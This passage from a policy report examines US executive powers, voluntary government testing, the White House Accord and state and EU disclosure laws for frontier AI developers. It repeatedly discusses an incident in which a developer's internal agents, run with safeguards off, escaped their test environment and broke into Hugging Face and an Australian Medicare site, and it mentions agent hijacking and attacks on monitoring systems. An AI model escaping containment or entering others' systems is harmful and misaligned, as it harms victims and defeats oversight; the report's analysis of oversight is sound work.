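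President Biden used the act's information powers in October 2023. His executive order required developers to report any plan to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected and how the model did in safety tests. The duty did not depend on a sale or release, so it covered models still in training. But it rested on an executive order rather than a new statute, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

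The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the usual basis for sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions in which foreign countries or their citizens have an interest. He could use the act to stop a developer from serving a hostile country, or to freeze the American assets of a foreign company that had stolen a model's weights. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models.

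Companies can challenge such orders in court. In 2020 judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok, partly because the act does not let presidents restrict the exchange of "informational materials" such as films and publications. A developer might argue that this exception also covers its model's answers.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that lied about its safeguards could be violating the ban on deception. A practice is unfair if it is likely to do consumers substantial harm, they can't reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh the harm. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can order companies to file special reports even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law.

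In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

A company can ask the FTC to narrow its demands, or refuse to comply until a judge orders it to. Stopping a practice takes longer still, because the FTC has to win a case or negotiate a settlement. Settlements can be severe. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the president, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, so a developer may reasonably doubt that an investigation is free of politics.

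### Do these powers reach a model inside the company?

Most of these powers give officials little direct control over a model that only the developer's staff use, because the company does not sell it and its weights may never leave the country. The table shows what each power would allow, though nobody has tested most of these uses in court.

| Power | What officials could do about a staff-only model | Main limit |
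|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep foreign staff away from it and stop the company sending the weights abroad | American staff can carry on |
| Supply-chain designation | Nothing directly | It affects only government work |
| Contract terms | Require better security or inspections | The company has to agree |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information, and perhaps claim computing capacity for defence work | It contains no clear power to have a model switched off |
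| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings with foreigners that involve the model | Purely domestic use has no obvious foreign link |
| FTC | Demand records, and ask a judge to stop a practice that endangers consumers | It is slow and needs evidence of likely harm |

The order of 12 June came closest to regulating internal use, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If 300 of a developer's 1,000 researchers were foreign nationals without permanent residence, a similar order on an internal model would lock out those 300 and might badly disrupt the work. The other 700, and any agents they had started, could keep using the model.

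These powers would have been little help during the Hugging Face attack. Even if officials had known on 8 July that OpenAI's agents had escaped, an export order would have changed which employees could work with the agents without stopping them. The FTC would have needed time to gather evidence and go to court. Officials' quickest option would have been to call OpenAI and ask it to stop the test.

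A developer would have reason to comply with such a request, because the executive can hurt its business in other ways. Officials could withhold an export licence for a product on sale until its developer paused a different, internal model. That would be legally risky, since officials are supposed to refuse a licence only for reasons related to the export. But Hegseth's ultimatum shows that officials are willing to threaten one part of a company's business to get their way on another. Existing law therefore gives the executive more influence over internal models than the statutes suggest, as long as officials know the models exist.

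### Speed against the risk of political use

The main advantage of existing executive powers is speed. Lutnick's letter took Fable and Mythos offline within hours, while Congress had passed no law on compulsory testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did most of the damage in about three days, so a power that takes weeks to use might be useless in a similar emergency. Officials who learned of an urgent danger in a model on sale would have good reason to want the same power that was used in June.

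The charge of vagueness is also well supported. The Commerce Department imposed a worldwide restriction and then lifted it, without giving reasons for either decision. In February Hegseth threatened to treat the same company as both indispensable and a danger. A developer cannot fix a problem if it cannot tell what officials object to, and it may conclude that pleasing them will protect it better than making its models safer.

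Evidence of political motives is strong in the Pentagon case and weak for the June order. Lin based her finding of retaliation on public statements by Trump and Hegseth, the Pentagon's hasty paperwork and Michael's friendly email, although the D.C. Circuit's majority did not see retaliation in the designation it reviewed. Nobody has produced comparable evidence about the June order, and the order's secrecy makes the suspicion hard to prove or dispel.

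Courts can correct misuse of these powers, but not always in time. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The June order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic would have had much weaker grounds for challenging it, because export decisions are mostly exempt from ordinary court review.

In June, Lutnick could still have restricted the models on Friday and sent Anthropic a written explanation on Monday. If the evidence was secret, he could have shown it to Anthropic staff with security clearances, since the Pentagon had already cleared the company to support top-secret work. Although urgency can justify acting before a hearing, it doesn't explain why the department had still given no reasons when it lifted the order.

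## How well has voluntary oversight by the executive worked?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was unusual. For most of that year, American officials learned about new models because developers agreed to show the models to them, and they influenced releases by making requests. The companies cooperated widely, and officials saw several models before customers did. It is much harder to establish what they did with what they learned, because they published little about it.

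### How a voluntary test runs

The developer and the testing centre first sign an agreement. According to NIST, the May 2026 agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release and do some of this work in classified facilities. The developer then gives the testers access to the model, usually through an account that lets them send it requests while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

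Developers often give testers a version of the model with fewer safeguards or none, because refusals can hide what a model can do. If that version can plan an attack, the testers know the model has that ability. They can then test how hard it is to get around the ordinary version's safeguards.

In a hacking test, the model might have to break into a practice network with known flaws. In a biology test, it might have to work out why a laboratory procedure failed, with experts marking its answers. Testers usually run older models on the same tasks for comparison.

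Testers also have to decide how many times to have the model attempt an attack. Suppose a model can complete a certain attack in one attempt out of 20. If the testers make ten attempts, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all of them fail, so they would probably conclude that the model can't do it. With 60 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 5%. A long attack can take many hours of computing per attempt, so a small team with a few weeks may be limited to ten.

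The centre shares its findings with the developer and with other agencies. Specialists from across government can join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The developer decides what to do about a bad result. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for a user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

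That case shows voluntary testing at its best, but OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed as much as the government did, and the repair was cheap. If testers instead find that a model is too good at hacking, the remedy may be to delay or restrict its release, which costs the company money. The centre cannot insist on either, but it can alert more powerful officials, who may ask the company to wait or may use the blunt legal powers that the Commerce Department turned to in June.

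### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their deals to match the Trump administration's priorities. These five companies are all the major American frontier developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

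The companies may have been trying to avoid stricter oversight. A day earlier, news outlets had reported that the White House was considering a compulsory review of new models. The negotiations must have begun before those reports, but developers could already see that Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The total does not separate tests of unreleased models from tests of products already on sale, and NIST's announcement contained no results. The total is therefore good evidence that developers gave CAISI access, but not that the tests made any model safer.

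### The June order

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a more regular arrangement. The NSA's director would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model still in development was likely to qualify for the 30-day early access, and could help officials choose the trusted partners who would get the model next.

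The order also ruled out licensing, so Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concluded that the administration wanted to see advanced models without having to approve them.

One gap is that the threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. A month earlier, the department had described CAISI as the industry's main contact in the government, so developers might reasonably have been unsure which agency to contact.

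A more serious gap concerns models that only the developer's staff use, because the 30 days count back from the first release to partners. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company announced its restricted release on 7 April. Under the June arrangement, the government could have received the model on 8 March, three weeks before the earliest known warning to top officials but 12 days after staff started using it.

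The 30 days never begin for a model that the developer does not plan to release. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one such model. OpenAI could have shown it to officials anyway, but nothing in the order would have prompted the company to do so.

### Who chooses the customers?

Officials began influencing releases before the agencies had finished designing the framework. In June, OpenAI showed the government three new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. The National reported that, at the government's request, OpenAI first offered them only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI said it did not want such previews to become a long-term solution and hoped to release the models more widely within weeks.

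This is the best public evidence that the executive can slow a release without issuing an order. But the Commerce Department had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models earlier the same month, so OpenAI could see what might happen to a company that displeased officials. The request may have worked largely because of that threat.

The preview also did not restrict OpenAI's own use of the models. In July, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face during one of the company's internal tests. Officials had already seen the model and persuaded OpenAI to limit who could buy access to it, but the danger came from how the company ran it internally, with some safeguards off and in an environment that the agents could escape.

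On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government was now dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed the story and named the government's programme as Gold Eagle. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly needed official approval for the partners in their restricted cybersecurity programmes. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

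Both accounts could be true if a company may refuse to join the programme but must accept the government's choices once it has joined. Under the June order, developers and officials were supposed to select partners together. If CNBC's sources were right, officials had used persuasion to gain something close to the licensing power that the order said it did not create. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but their account fits the administration's earlier objection to giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos.

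Officials may have good reasons to choose an AI developer's customers. They might know that a company employs foreign spies, or that a power-grid operator urgently needs help finding flaws in its software. They might also favour political friends, or keep scarce computing capacity for federal agencies. Published criteria would help outsiders tell these motives apart.

Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the testing framework took shape in August with many details still confidential. CBS News reported in September that the administration had not published the framework. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to do well on them, and some would describe attacks in enough detail to help an attacker. These reasons hardly apply to the procedure, because attackers would gain little from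 knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can dispute a result.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign the accord.

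Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

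The Accord covers some of what the June order left out. It addresses biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and it applies during training, before any release. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems unexpectedly, as happened at Hugging Face two months earlier.

But under the Accord, the companies hire their own auditors instead of being checked by the government, and there is no common method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the agency what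 role government testing would have if companies were also being encouraged to set up their own evaluations.

Deadlines came later, when officials met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor saw anything important.

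The Accord's weakness is that a company can break it without legal penalty. Public promises still have some force, because a company that broke one would embarrass a president who can hurt its business. How much force they have depends on the president's priorities. Trump might be angry at a company whose agents attacked a bank but tolerate one that skipped an audit to beat a Chinese rival.

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force in October and told its head, Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Reuters. Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who called Anthropic hostile in his March memo, also has a role. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and that risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights may get less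 attention.

As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton is well placed to hear about stolen model weights. But Clayton is now responsible both for keeping American developers ahead and for helping to decide when one of their models is too dangerous, and those aims can conflict.

### A small centre with changing leaders

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, while the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic alone was worth up to $200 million. The government can do somewhat more than CAISSI's budget alone would allow, because the NSA and other agencies have their own specialists and can join the tests. But the centre has to follow at least five developers, each of which may produce several models a year, and it also assesses foreign models.

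Even a well-funded testing centre would struggle to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Earlier methods would check only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. The agent might have made a huge mistake along the way, and testers would have to examine every step to find it.

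The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials worried about his links to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

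Burns's former employment raised a reasonable question about conflicts of interest, although he had given up his shares. But few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model. If officials exclude anybody with ties to a company they dislike, they will have even fewer candidates, and the next director may hesitate to report unwelcome findings.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain models performed. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This request is only weak evidence that OpenAI wants strict oversight. A company may want a stronger government tester because a good result would reassure customers, or because it prefers one federal examiner to many state ones.

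The centre has made some of its work public. In November, NIST's page for the centre still featured an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Testers can download that model's published weights without asking Z.ai, and they have no partnership with the company to protect. Publishing findings about an unreleased American model is riskier, because the developer could respond to an embarrassing report by refusing access to its next model.

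In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

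Critics fear that political advisers could soften or bury a finding to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Influence matters because a test is useless if nobody with power reads the result. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on evidence that the company considered weak. A technical adviser close to the decision might have prevented the restrictions or explained the danger better.

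No evidence has emerged that the White House changed a test result. But Burns's dismissal shows that officials cared about the politics of who ran the tests, and now that publication has ended, outsiders would struggle to notice any interference. CAISI's mission could also bias its testing, even without pressure from above. It is supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and a report that an American model was dangerous could give those governments a reason to regulate it.

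### What the British institute does differently

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no stronger legal powers than CAISI. No Act of Parliament lets it demand a model or block a release, so it too relies on developers' consent, which came slowly at first. In April 2024, Politico reported that several companies had still not given the institute models before release, five months after they agreed to government testing at an international summit.

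The main difference between UK AISI and CAISI is money. UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, eight times CAISI's, so it can hire more specialists and run more of the repeated attempts that a reliable test needs. Britain has no developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, so UK AISI spends most of this money examining other countries' products.

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They published joint reports about four weeks after the Claude model's release and about two weeks after o1's. In the American team's hacking exercises, o1 solved 45% of 40 tasks, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. The reports described what the institutes had tried, how each model compared with others and where the tests were too limited to support a firm conclusion.

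UK AISI continued to publish in 2026. In April it released its own evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. These details are more useful to a hospital's security staff than a general warning that the model is dangerous.

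The British record suggests that a government can publish test results without losing access to developers' models. Developers may also find it easier to be open with British testers because Britain has less power over them. If UK AISI objects to a model from an American developer such as Anthropic, British ministers can restrict its sale at home but cannot order the company to switch it off everywhere, whereas an American official who sees the same result might do so.

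UK AISI's independence has limits too. It sits in a department that also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and ministers have signed cooperation agreements with several of them, so it could face the same temptation to avoid upsetting a company. Outsiders are more likely to notice if it gives in, because they can compare its published results with the developer's own and with later experience of the model.

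### Who else should know?

Telling only the executive makes sense in the first hours of an emergency. Officials can act faster than a legislature, and a small group is less likely to leak the details of an unfixed flaw. But it is inadequate as a permanent arrangement, because if the president's advisers see a worrying test result and do nothing, nobody else can question that decision. The advisers may have their own reasons not to act, since agencies want to use the same models and Trump wants American developers to stay ahead.

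Congress already has a way to oversee secret programmes. The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of both chambers "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. Whenever a model crossed the NSA's threshold, officials could similarly send a few members of Congress a written notice with the test results and the executive's decision. The release would not need the members' approval, but they could ask why officials had ignored a warning.

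Secret briefings can leave legislators almost powerless, though. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate a secret NSA surveillance programme because secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. Legislators who received AI test results would need technical staff with security clearances. Written results would also reduce misunderstandings like the one in June, when Senator Mark Warner's public summary of a private conversation made authorised tests of Mythos sound like a real break-in.

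Allied governments also need information, because their hospitals, banks and power grids run much of the same software as American ones. Australia was not told about the Medicare break-in until 29 days after OpenAI's security staff had recorded it. A sensible arrangement would require a warning within hours to any government whose systems an agent had entered, and allow more time to share ordinary test results. The joint tests of 2024 showed that two allied institutes could examine the same unreleased model and agree on a public report.

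The American government may be reluctant to share unflattering results, since an ally could use them to justify a ban. It could compromise by sharing the findings on condition that the ally keep them confidential until release. A small group of trusted institutes could start sharing findings on these terms without waiting for a treaty.

The public could get a short report once a model was on sale or its developer had fixed the flaws that testers found. The report would state how long the testers had, whether they received a version without safeguards, what they tested and whether the developer changed anything as a result. It would leave out attack instructions and the classified questions. Customers could then see whether the government had examined a model for 30 days or only two.

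Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities may need more than a report to defend themselves. In the June order, Trump told CISA to help them get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Before a new model goes on sale, officials could warn them about the kinds of attack it makes easier, without revealing which programs are vulnerable.

Publishing test reports has a drawback in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that expects a bad report can refuse the test. Officials could respond by naming developers that refuse, which would make a refusal more revealing. That would work for a model on sale, because the public knows it exists. But a developer could keep an internal model secret, and neither officials nor the public would know there was a model to test.

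## What could a law make developers reveal, and who would check it?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to tell state officials about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws apply to some models that a voluntary testing scheme would miss. But officials will mostly receive the developer's own account of the danger, and of the three states, only Illinois will make developers pay an outsider to check it.

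### What the laws require

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these larger companies to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally and from theft of unreleased weights. The company decides what to promise in its framework, but the state can seek a penalty if the company breaks those promises. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot see these summaries.

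Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. A developer would therefore not have to report that a foreign government had stolen its most dangerous model if nobody had been hurt yet.

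New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition with a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) pointed out, so a company there can investigate for weeks before its 15 days begin.

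Large developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of them. A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The list will help officials know which companies to question, but Kwon and Casper note that it will not identify those companies' internal models.

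Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and regulators presume that a company following the code is complying with the act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to meet the duties in some other way.

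A company that has signed the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code defines incidents more broadly than the American laws do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the definition includes major cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and theft of model weights.

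| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; only large ones send summaries | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents in 15 days; summaries every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents in 72 hours; summaries every three months | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
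| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Incidents in 72 hours; summaries every three months; audit report within 30 days of receiving it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Model reports; serious incidents | AI Office, and national authorities for incidents | Model reports before sale; incidents in 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

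All three states also require a developer to alert the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

The EU's fines are much larger than California's. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California, which a company that size might regard as a minor expense. The Commission could enforce the EU's rules only from 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

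Federal rules may displace the state laws. A week before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own if those rules are at least as strict and require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

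### What officials would learn about an internal model

A summary of risk can leave out most of what an official would want to know. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort the useful information into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** what internal models can do that public ones cannot, how they score on tests of AI research skills, and how much of the company's computing they use.
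- **Usage:** which jobs staff give the models, how long the models work without human direction, and how many changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors and restrains its models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards.
- **Governance:** who may use the models, which uses the company forbids, and what it does when a model behaves worryingly.

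The table compares these categories with the texts of the state laws and with published accounts of the EU code.

| Category | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Partly, through risk summaries that need not include test scores | Yes, for models going on the market |
| Usage | Barely, since a developer need not list the models' jobs or how independently they work | Yes, for models going on the market, including their use in developing other models |
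| Safety mitigations | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Governance | Yes, and Illinois auditors will assess internal controls | Yes |

For a model that never goes on sale, the EU's AI Office mainly has the company's general safety framework, according to Kwon and Casper.

The largest gap in the state laws is how developers use their models, which was crucial in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have sent California a summary of the risks from its research model without mentioning that hundreds of agents were working on long hacking tasks with some safeguards off. An official who knew that might have asked how OpenAI kept the agents off the internet.

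Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not answer every question, so they pick four to start with. They would ask a company how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, and how many changes to its training systems are reviewed by human experts. They want updates every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

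The most sensitive information would go only to regulators or trusted outsiders. A public description of a monitoring system could help someone evade it, and news that a company had moved much of its computing to internal research might push rivals to do the same.

Charnock and colleagues also think developers have little reason to mislead regulators, because the developers' published frameworks create a written record that could later expose any deception. This deterrent is weak for internal models, since the truth about them may never come out. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, and cite METR's concern that a company under pressure to disclose its internal practices may examine them less closely.

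### Would these laws have revealed the Medicare break-in?

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August 2026, and the company emailed the Australian agency 29 days later, on 10 September. SB 53 was already in force, but it probably didn't require a report, because the break-in injured no one, as far as is publicly known, and did nowhere near $1 billion of damage. Breaking into someone else's website is also different from deceiving OpenAI to get round its monitoring.

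If California had counted every break-in by a developer's agents as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report this one by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. With the same wider definition and New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have had to report by 15 August.

The EU code's existing rules might have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline would have been 17 August. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the duty covers a model's whole life, including the time before release. But OpenAI could have argued that a breach of a statistics website was not serious enough, or that the rules did not cover this model because it was not on sale in Europe.

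Either report would have gone to officials in California or Brussels, not to the Australian government. California's officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require anyone to warn the victim. Shorter reporting deadlines also don't reduce the time a company takes to notice an incident. The agent broke in on 18 June, up to 55 days before OpenAI's staff recorded it. That is almost twice the delay that disappointed the Australian prime minister.

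### What an auditor can check

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer it regulates to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

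An auditor could discover that a company skipped a safeguard test it had promised to run before using a model internally. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company whose framework promises very little could pass easily. An annual audit may also come too late, since an auditor who visits every January would learn about a July incident six months afterwards.

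A bill in Congress would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, a federal official would license outside verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire one for continuing assessments. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a weak framework could fail even if the company followed it fully. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.

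The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats will control Congress in 2027 and several proposals would require incident reports or continuous independent evaluation, but legislators have not agreed on which ideas to adopt or whether to override state laws.

Illinois lets each company choose its auditor. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient. The state requires auditors to be competent but doesn't license them. A licence would give an auditor something to lose besides the client, because the state could revoke it. Two California measures of 2026 address who may audit or certify AI. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to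 approve private bodies that would certify AI models.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may see warning signs long before an auditor arrives, as some at OpenAI did weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its response. If an employee proves in court that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

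But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whose job is something else, but who discovered a dangerous model, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report suspected legal violations, so it is little help if the danger breaks no law. The special protections also do not cover employees who tell a journalist or warn a foreign victim such as Services Australia.

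Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act itself, although New York's labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois has special protections like California's and has extended its general whistleblower law to people who report violations of the new act. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblowing rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

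A whistleblower can tell officials things that a company would not put in a report, such as how casually its staff dismissed a warning. But this depends on someone recognising the danger and being willing to risk a well-paid career.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could look for problems without waiting for an employee to complain. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators whether or not its rivals did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Under the White House Accord, developers agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. These auditors may be a weaker check, because a company could apparently meet that commitment by hiring an auditor who only visits.

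Outsiders had already done similar work on a smaller scale. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint assessment of the risks of internal use. Rival companies can evidently let the same outsiders study their secret models.

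However, a company that invites evaluators in can limit what they see, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, or ask them to leave. Evaluators who want to be invited back may also soften their criticism.

A contract could help by guaranteeing evaluators access for a fixed period and letting them say publicly if the company cut it short, which would give the public reason to be suspicious. But the company could still refuse to sign or renew the contract, so only a law could give evaluators a right to continued access.

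### Inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, usually at least two per site. The operator has to give them an office and the same access to the plant as its own employees. The inspectors visit the control room, watch staff carry out tests and repairs, and read internal reports of faults. The NRC employs them and moves them to another plant after several years so that they do not become too friendly with the operator.

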